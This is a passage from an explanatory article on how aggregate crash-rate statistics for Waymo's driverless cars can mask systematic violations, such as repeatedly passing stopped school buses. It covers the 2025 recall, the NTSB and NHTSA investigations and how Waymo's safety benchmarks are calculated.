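# Headline safety statistics that hide systematic rule violations

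## What a crash rate counts and what it leaves out

A driverless car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver on watch. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation by level, and driverless cars are Level 4. The Level 2 systems in many new cars also steer and brake, but they need an alert driver who can take over at any moment. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed. When a car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can request advice from a person elsewhere. The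 industry calls this remote assistance, and the software keeps driving.

Companies and regulators tend to lead with a single overall safety figure. Waymo's headline figure is 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 271.3 million rider-only miles (Waymo's term for miles with no human driver in the car) up to June 2026. But Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query investigates whether a recall's repair was adequate. Both records can be accurate because a crash rate and a record of rule-breaking measure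 different things.

### Crashes per mile

A crash rate is a number of crashes divided by a distance, usually a million miles:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles × 1,000,000

The distance matters because fleets grow. A company that doubles its mileage will have roughly twice as many crashes even if its cars drive exactly as before. To judge whether a rate is good, analysts compare it with a human benchmark, the estimated rate of human drivers in the same places. The headline percentage follows:

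reduction = 1 − (fleet rate ÷ human benchmark)

Crash risk is very different on city streets and country roads, so a national average is a poor benchmark for a taxi service in San Francisco. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built their benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, and matched it to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving.

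Every crash rate also has a severity threshold. Waymo publishes separate figures for crashes with any injury, with serious injury or worse, and with an airbag deployment. It gives none for deaths alone because they are still too rare. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a US rate of 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so even a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have only a handful of deaths to compare.

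Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, but the Standing General Order (SGO), a US order issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS also compared Waymo with human drivers, using only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo had 68% fewer between 2021 and 2024. The evidence for Waymo's good record therefore does not come only from Waymo's own analysis, though IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage.

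### Crashes and violations

A crash is a collision that causes damage or injury. A traffic violation is a breach of a traffic rule, regardless of the outcome. The two overlap less than one might expect. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so it counts a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind at a red light. Such crashes are common in the federal data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed the SGO reports of all operators and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them.

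A car can also break traffic law without hitting anything. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students with its stop arms out, which Texas law forbids. Five other vehicles passed the same bus and no crash occurred, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The episode therefore doesn't affect a crash rate. Waymo also distinguishes safe driving from following the law. Vishay Nihalani, one of its directors, said of the Austin incidents that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars must follow the rules of the road, Good Morning America reported.

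A violation class is a set of breaches of the same rule in the same kind of situation, such as passing a stopped school bus. The breaches in a class may be scattered errors with little in common, or they may be systematic, meaning they share a cause and recur when similar conditions arise.

A systematic violation need not happen every time. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains the term "triggering condition" from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions. It means a specific circumstance in which a weakness of the system can lead to hazardous behaviour. The car drives correctly without the trigger, so a low overall frequency of violations may only mean that the trigger is uncommon. Waymo described a fault of this kind in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for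 a school bus drove on too early if the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A systematic violation also need not be a malfunction. Tesla programmed one of its driver-supervised systems to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and a recall followed.

The same rule violation can appear overnight in thousands of automated cars that share a computer driver. Human drivers break rules too, but each has separate habits. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that using the same computer driver in every vehicle lets a whole fleet learn from one car's experience, but also exposes the whole fleet to the same failure.

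### Four ways a good crash rate can coexist with a systematic violation

Most obviously, a crash rate leaves out violations that don't result in a crash. To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, so in this respect it is narrower than the federal reports. If a Waymo car cut across a junction and two other drivers collided while avoiding it, the published rate would not include that crash. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, say openly that research on safety impact "evaluates aggregate performance" instead of concentrating on isolated behaviours.

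A per-mile crash rate also dilutes any situation that arises rarely, because the denominator includes every mile driven, whether or not the rule in question applied there. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Three months later the company's chief safety officer referred to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", in a statement that Education Week (2026) quoted. If "thousands" meant five thousand (a guess), a car would meet a school bus about once every 400 miles. Most of Waymo's research also pools all rider-only miles to date, across software releases, so years of driving without a fault can dilute the effect of one that arrives with a new release.

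Most violations do no harm, through luck or something close to it. For a child to be hurt beside a school bus, the child has to be in the road as the car goes by, and the car has to fail to avoid the child. Waymo addressed the second condition in its recall report, fairly noting that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. But a short run of harmless violations is weak evidence that the risk is low. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Taken alone, and assuming that each pass carries the same independent risk, 12 passes without a crash are compatible at 95% confidence with a crash risk as high as 22% per pass.

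When harm does occur, gains elsewhere can outweigh it in the overall crash rate. An ADS improves on human drivers more in some types of crash than in others. Waymo has 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than its benchmark but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Jang also found, across all operators, that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. These categories describe how a crash happened or who was in it, but not which rule a driver broke. If a Waymo car injured a child while illegally passing a school bus, Waymo would count the case as a pedestrian crash. It has had 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries, where the benchmark predicts 93, so an eighth would lower that reduction by about one percentage point.

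Koopman and Widen describe two extreme hypothetical outcomes. In one, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but each remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. They concede that neither is likely in such a pure form. Both would still count as large successes if judged only by total deaths.

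### An invented fleet

This worked example shows the size of the effect. All the numbers are invented, though the crash rates are close to Waymo's real ones. A fleet drives 100 million miles and has 70 injury crashes. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have 350. The fleet's rate is 0.7 per million miles against 3.5 for human drivers, or 80% lower. The fleet also meets 10,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 1,000 of them. The right-hand column gives the figures if two of those passes each add an injury crash.

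| Invented numbers | No crash at a bus | Two crashes at buses |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, fleet | 70 | 72 |
| Injury crashes, human benchmark | 350 | 350 |
| Headline reduction | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Stopped school buses met | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Illegal passes per bus met | 10% | 10% |

The fleet breaks this rule one time in ten, which changes the headline crash reduction by only 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone could change it more. For a count of 70 random events, the usual 95% interval runs from about 55 to 88, which here means a reduction anywhere between 75% and 84%. It would take 18 extra injury crashes beside school buses to bring the reduction below 75%, and 280 to bring the fleet level with human drivers. If engineers fixed the fault completely, the reduction would rise from 79.4% to 80.0%, a change too small to distinguish from random variation.

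Dividing the violations by miles does not help much either. A thousand passes in 100 million miles is one per 100,000 miles, which suggests careful driving. It is more informative to divide by opportunities, the occasions on which the rule applied and the fleet could have broken it, which gives a violation rate of 10% here.

Human drivers might do better or worse at the same buses, but the example has no benchmark for them. The 10% figure also doesn't show whether the passes have a common cause. If 1,200 of the buses were on the far side of a wide undivided road, and 950 of the 1,000 passes happened there, the fleet would be passing 79% of the far-side buses and fewer than 1% of the others. That pattern would suggest a systematic violation, even though the cars stopped correctly for about one in five far-side buses.

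### The order of an evaluation

Someone who has to evaluate such a fleet, or judge another person's evaluation of it, can take the questions in this order:

1. Read the headline. Note which crashes it counts, over how many miles, and against which human benchmark.
2. Find what the company and the regulators disclose about violations, and consider who would have noticed the rest. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report about a single car, with no crash and no injury on file.
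3. Sort the violations by type. A list of fifty assorted complaints looks quite different if forty of them concern one rule.
4. Count the opportunities for each type and calculate the rate per opportunity, for human drivers as well if anyone has the data.
5. Test for a shared cause. Breaches that cluster under particular conditions, or that began with a particular software release, are unlikely to be scattered error.
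6. Check the fix. The repair under a recall is the remedy, which for an ADS is usually a software update, and the rate per opportunity should fall once every car has it.
7. Decide, with the crash record and the violation record side by side. In practice US recalls have tended to address specific dangerous behaviours, Koopman and Widen note, and it would take a dramatic change of approach for regulators to ban a whole vehicle over its overall crash rate.

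## Waymo's cars and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, called the stop arm, from its left side. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state requires drivers in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but the laws differ for wider and divided roads. In Texas, a driver also breaks the law by stopping and then driving on while the signals are still on, which is what happened in many of the Waymo cases.

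### Atlanta, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street, facing the bus's right side. The car stopped, then turned slightly right to avoid the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front while students were getting off on the right, passing the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close to it. The car then drove down the road past the bus's entire left side, including the extended stop arm.

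Waymo said at the time that the car could not see the stop sign or the flashing lights, according to *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*, and the company later updated the software for this scenario. Waymo's explanation fits the car's first position, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but it is less convincing for what happened next, when the car passed the front of the bus and then the stop arm.

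On 17 October, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, numbered PE25013. The incident file consisted of one media report, but NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, based on its discussions with Waymo about the incident and the fleet's mileage, which had passed 100 million miles in July. The mileage matters because the cars share a computer driver, so if one car makes a manoeuvre in front of a camera, others have probably made it with no camera nearby.

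### Austin's bus cameras

Evidence for that inference soon came from Texas. In 2024 the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Atlanta incident prompted the district to search its footage for Waymo cars. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that its bus drivers had not reported any. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Staff could also easily have overlooked a few Waymo cars a month among so many.

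In the videos, some of the cars did not stop for the bus. Others drove past the first of its two stop arms, braked abruptly alongside, and then passed the second. Others stopped briefly, then moved around the bus a few seconds later while the arm was still out. NewsNation reported that children were visible in six of the videos that the local station KXAN reviewed.

Waymo was already working on the problem. It later told NHTSA that its engineers had noticed an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and that they had found a fault in the software in October. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo evidently tracks how often its cars pass stopped buses, but it gave no rates in the recall report.

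On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one of those five, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. It continued through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped. The lawyers also asked Waymo to suspend service during morning and afternoon bus hours, but Waymo declined.

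Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, so the rollout had only begun when it gave its assurance. The 19 videos run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five later passes therefore all happened during the rollout, when some cars may still have had the old software. The assurance was premature, but these passes can't show whether the completed update worked.

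### The recall

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped running cars during school bus hours or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

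The next day NHTSA sent Waymo a much longer list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the denominator needed to calculate violations per encounter. It also asked how remote assistance helped decide whether a car could move past a bus. NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving, so Waymo could not limit its answers to the onboard software. The company had until 20 January 2026 to reply.

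Waymo announced the recall on Friday 5 December and filed it on the 10th under the number 25E084 (25E-084 in some documents). The filing covers 3,067 vehicles, all with the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS, and describes the fault in some detail:

1. The software had long included features to stop a Waymo car from holding up priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.
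3. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

Getting out of a bus's way is normally good driving. Waymo says the features were in earlier releases without causing this behaviour, and that the fault appeared only when a change elsewhere in the software triggered them at the wrong moment. The correction reverses the priority, so that the car stays put for a school bus with active signals rather than clearing the way. The same release included other improvements to driving around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

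A recall usually sends owners to a dealer for a repair. Waymo owned every affected car and had updated them all between 5 and 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall in December. The recall therefore only put an existing fix on the federal record. Several news reports correctly describe later violations as coming "after the recall", but the fix was complete by 17 November, so its effectiveness is better judged from that date.

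Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, introduced the recall by saying that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (a reduction of about 92%). But high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", Peña said in the statement, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson gave CBS News the same figure, along with a fivefold reduction in injury crashes of all kinds. The pedestrian figure is relevant to the general danger that Waymo's cars pose to people on foot but, like any overall crash rate, it would barely reflect illegal passes of school buses.

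Axios reported that Waymo also believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. This second claim is more relevant because it concerns violation rates, and it could be checked with the right data. According to the recall report, Waymo's board considered human violation rates, but the report contains no figures for human drivers or Waymo's cars.

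Waymo's account of the fault also leaves part of the record unexplained. The 12 citations that the company linked to the fault date from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by the end of that period, so at least seven either drew no citation or drew one that Waymo did not link to the fault. The recall also concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, but some of the cars in the Austin videos did neither. Atlanta's schools count violations from May 2025, according to Blad. If the first one happened that month, it came before the August release. These details suggest that the recalled fault was one of several causes.

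### Violations after the update

In early December, Austin ISD offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked, said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director. But Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards, Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News. On 19 December, a bus camera filmed a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane while a child was getting ready to cross to a waiting bus, Blad reported.

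By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 passes in total. The first 19 all happened before the rollout ended, so about five happened in Austin afterward, over a period that included the winter holiday. This figure is approximate because the district did not publish a dated list with the new total.

On 23 January the NTSB opened its own investigation. The agency can recommend safety measures but cannot enforce them. It said it would examine how Waymo's cars interact with school buses stopped for students, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Peña welcomed the investigation as a chance to show the agency how Waymo approaches safety. Peña also said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

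Neither Austin ISD nor the federal agencies have reported a collision in any of the school bus incidents. A Waymo car did hit a child that day near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The girl had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. The crash did not appear to involve a school bus, and NHTSA investigated it separately. It belongs in Waymo's crash record, but it is not evidence of how the cars respond to a stop arm.

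### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

The NTSB has described one of the passes in detail. It happened at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no median. The weather was clear, the road dry and the sun up. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was travelling east, towards the bus from the opposite direction. According to the preliminary report that the NTSB released on 3 March, the events went as follows:

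1. The Waymo car stopped in its lane. It was the first vehicle in either direction to stop for the bus.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The car's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus, this time heading east in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
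6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The human driver behind it followed.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported the incident under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline goes further than the NTSB did, since the agency called its information preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause. The agent's answer was wrong, but the software and the design of the system also contributed.

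The software at first responded correctly, stopping the car and holding it there when several people did not stop. The recalled fault does not appear in the NTSB's account, since the car did not drive on to avoid blocking the bus. However, the software could not determine for itself whether the bus's signals were active, even in good light and with two stop arms out. School Bus Fleet, citing KXAN, reports that Waymo has since been testing with the district's buses to learn more about their stop-arm lights. This suggests that Waymo also thinks the car's ability to recognise the signals needs work.

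The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake or described what the agent could see, how sharp the picture was, or how long the agent had to answer. A narrow or delayed view could have misled most people. Without those details, it is unclear whether this was one person's lapse or an error that other agents would repeat.

Waymo decided when a car should ask for help, what it should ask, and how it should act on the reply, so its design determined how much damage a wrong answer could do. In this case one "No" was enough to send the car past a bus that still had its arms out, and the NTSB mentions no second check. The answer was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A car does need some way to move on, or it could wait indefinitely beside an empty parked bus. But Waymo could have required more than a single answer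 before the car moved on, such as confirmation from a second agent.

Waymo's update addressed a car that misjudged whether it was in the way. The update could have worked as intended and still not prevented the pass on East Oltorf Street, which had a different cause. Both failures pose the same danger to a child at the bus stop and belong to the same violation class, but an engineer would have to fix them separately.

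Another incident occurred two days later, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB then added a 25 March incident to its investigation, in which a Waymo passed a bus that had stopped for students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

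### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006 in its place. The query covers 2,895 cars with the fifth-generation system, about three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it. In the opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency wrote that it knew of "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of those it had identified in the earlier evaluation came after 17 November 2025. It withheld the total and the number of incidents reported by Waymo as confidential. The only category with a visible count contains eight traffic citations from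 Austin.

A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA's statement that the "majority" of incidents came after the update does show that the update did not end the problem. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the update when the query opened, and the fleet drove far more miles in that time. Determining whether the rate fell would take a proper statistical test.

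The public counts don't reliably show how many incidents NHTSA is considering, partly because they cover different periods and measure different things.

| Who reported it | Where | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD | Austin | 19 violations | 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| FOX 7 Austin | Austin | 20 violations | August to early December 2025 |
| School Transportation News | Austin | 24 violations | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
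| Blad | Austin | 23 violations | School year to late January 2026 |
| Blad | Atlanta | 9 violations | May 2025 to late January 2026 |
| Waymo, to NHTSA | Not stated | 12 citations linked to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| NHTSA, quoted by Bot Mutiny | Austin | 8 citations | Not stated |

Some of the differences are minor, such as Austin's total, which was 24 in one report and, without explanation, 23 in a slightly later one. Others could mislead a reader. When the recall query became public in November 2026, Claims Journal gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, both lower than the totals the two districts had reported by January. The Atlanta figure matches the number of notices the city's police had sent Waymo by December 2025, each with a $1,000 fine (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

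A bigger puzzle is how most of the incidents could have happened after the update. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later incidents. The public record for Austin contains about six, including about five by mid-January and the one in March. Either NHTSA's list leaves out many of the early Austin cases, as the figure of eight citations might suggest, or it includes many later incidents that no school district has made public. The second explanation is plausible because NHTSA can require Waymo to report incidents that the company found in its own data.

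Such incidents would mostly occur where nobody else was counting them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman calls the filmed cases "the tip of an iceberg" that probably extends to cities without cameras on their buses. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by Waymo cars. The cars may behave better there, or the district may just have fewer ways of detecting violations.

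Waymo responded to the recall query by saying that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny. This is consistent with the public record, in which the last reported pass in Austin was on 25 March. It is also encouraging, since Austin's cameras had caught about 1.5 Waymo cars a week the previous autumn, and Waymo made the statement more than two months into a new school year. But the period also includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or police officer to catch the violation and someone to issue the citation. The first event that Waymo itself attributed to the recalled fault, on 22 September 2025, never led to one. The car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring.

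## Reading a published crash comparison

Waymo responded to the school bus recall partly by pointing to its crash record, and the strength of that response depends on how Waymo calculates its figures. The figures come from its Safety Impact Hub, a web page launched in September 2024 and updated roughly every quarter. The release with data up to June 2026 covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can work out the underlying counts. For example, it reports 94.8% fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 55. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 58 such crashes, and Waymo had 3.

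| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The headline 95% reduction is based on three crashes. The count seems to have stood at three for some time. An earlier Waymo release reported a 92% reduction (35 fewer serious crashes), and Waymo (2026) reported 94% (47 fewer) for driving up to March 2026. Both figures imply three crashes. The percentage has risen because the fleet kept adding miles without another serious crash. That is a good sign, though the latest months may be incomplete, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it and lists it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

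### What Waymo counts

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports it must file under the SGO. It counts an injury crash when the report alleges an injury of any severity to anyone involved, including people on foot or in other vehicles, or when the severity is unknown but the narrative mentions an injury. Staff also check the video for airbags that went off in a third vehicle. The main exclusions are crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and cars in a legal parking space, which police data treat as fixed objects. These rules are fairly broad, and outsiders can check them because Waymo publishes the report number of every crash it includes.

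The hub counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo car usually collides with a vehicle from outside the fleet, so each crash usually adds one vehicle to Waymo's count, and the matching human figure is 3.3. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 would make its cars look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

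Waymo sometimes claims more in its publicity than on the hub. In September 2026, it described the 841 fewer injury crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury, with a footnote explaining that it assumed one injured person per crash. "At least" is too strong because 841 is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and most of it comes from the human benchmark.

The definitions have also changed over time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in Waymo's first paper of this kind, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles. The hub now lists 0.67. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that performance got worse, because Waymo started including injuries of unknown severity in October 2024 and the mix of cities is different.

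Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes why it removed two of the milder outcomes from the comparison. It took police-reported crashes off the web page in June 2025 because California's records miss many crashes that only damage property, although the figures remained in a download. Three months later it stopped comparing crashes with any property damage. An amendment to the SGO had removed the duty to report some minor crashes but kept it for others, such as those where the automated vehicle struck something, and no data on human drivers follow the same rule. Both reasons are sound, but the hub no longer shows how Waymo compares with human drivers in minor crashes.

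### The human benchmark

Waymo takes its police and mileage data from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. The files for the releases up to September 2025 are labeled "2022 benchmark", so Waymo apparently compared several years of its own driving with a single year of human driving. Waymo then makes two adjustments, both of which raise the benchmark.

**Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report every injury crash, but people often don't call the police. A study for NHTSA estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police record only 68 of every 100, the correction is

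corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

which multiplies the benchmark by about 1.47. Without it, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction therefore matters, but the result doesn't depend on it. The 32% is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

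**Where the cars drive.** City centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, and taxis spend more time there than most cars do. Waymo divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

In an invented example, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving downtown, the human benchmark adjusted for location would be 5.2. Some differences can't be adjusted for. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't also adjust for time of day.

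The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison estimates what happens when Waymo's cars replace average human driving. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Public data also isn't good enough to build a benchmark of human taxi drivers. The age of the cars could matter too, since newer ones have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined this using liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

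### Confidence intervals and small numbers

The hub's 95% confidence intervals show how far chance alone could have moved the crash counts. For three serious crashes, the interval for the underlying average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the expected 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. For the 183 injury crashes, the same calculation gives 79% to 85%. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore less striking but more precise than the 95% reduction in serious crashes. Neither interval allows for errors in the benchmark.

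Small crash counts are a bigger problem when the data are split by city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, so an equally safe fleet would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo doesn't divide its results further, for instance by software release, because each division reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. That reason is hard to dispute for serious injuries but weaker for injury crashes in general, because the fleet now covers more than four million miles a week. Subtracting the March 2026 data release from the June one leaves roughly 28 injury crashes in three months, where human drivers would have had about 162. That is about 83% fewer, in line with the full record. The result is rough, since it relies on rounded figures and Waymo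 may have revised older cases, but it suggests that Waymo could publish quarterly results for injury crashes. That would make it easier to notice if a new software release made the cars drive worse.

### What a breakdown by crash type can show

The hub does sort crashes by type, using the eleven groups that Kusano and colleagues adapted from standard crash databases. These are the main groups for injury crashes:

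| Crash type | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Intersections account for almost half of the 841 crashes avoided. The 96% reduction in intersection crashes has been stable, since Waymo reported the same figure after 56.7 million miles. Jang found something similar without using mileage. Across all the companies that file federal reports, the share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half the share among human drivers' crashes.

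Front-to-rear crashes are now nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those human drivers would have had. In most of them, another driver hits the Waymo car from behind. Waymo's software has less control over that driver, but it still has some influence, because braking abruptly makes such crashes more likely. If Waymo's cars braked abruptly much more often than people do, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. The IIHS study described below found a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but it included only 13 such crashes, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

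A breakdown by crash type doesn't show which violations, if any, led to the crashes. An intersection crash may happen because the Waymo car ran a red light, because the other driver did, or without either of them breaking a rule. One kind of violation can also lead to several types of crash. A car that illegally passes a school bus might hit a child, meet an oncoming vehicle head-on, or brake so late that the driver behind runs into it. The 96% figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely get into injury crashes at intersections, but it doesn't measure how often they run red lights.

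Information about fault would narrow the gap a little. Waymo doesn't publish any because it considers fault a legal question. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. They had to rely on the companies' own descriptions, which may play down the car's role. Jang tested this with a language model. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle from the company's narrative in only 7 of them.

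The hub's comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. It offers no evidence about freeway construction zones, for example.

### The IIHS study

The most useful check on Waymo's figures comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. Waymo corrects the human data upwards to include unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers did the opposite and removed the automated crashes that a person would not have reported:

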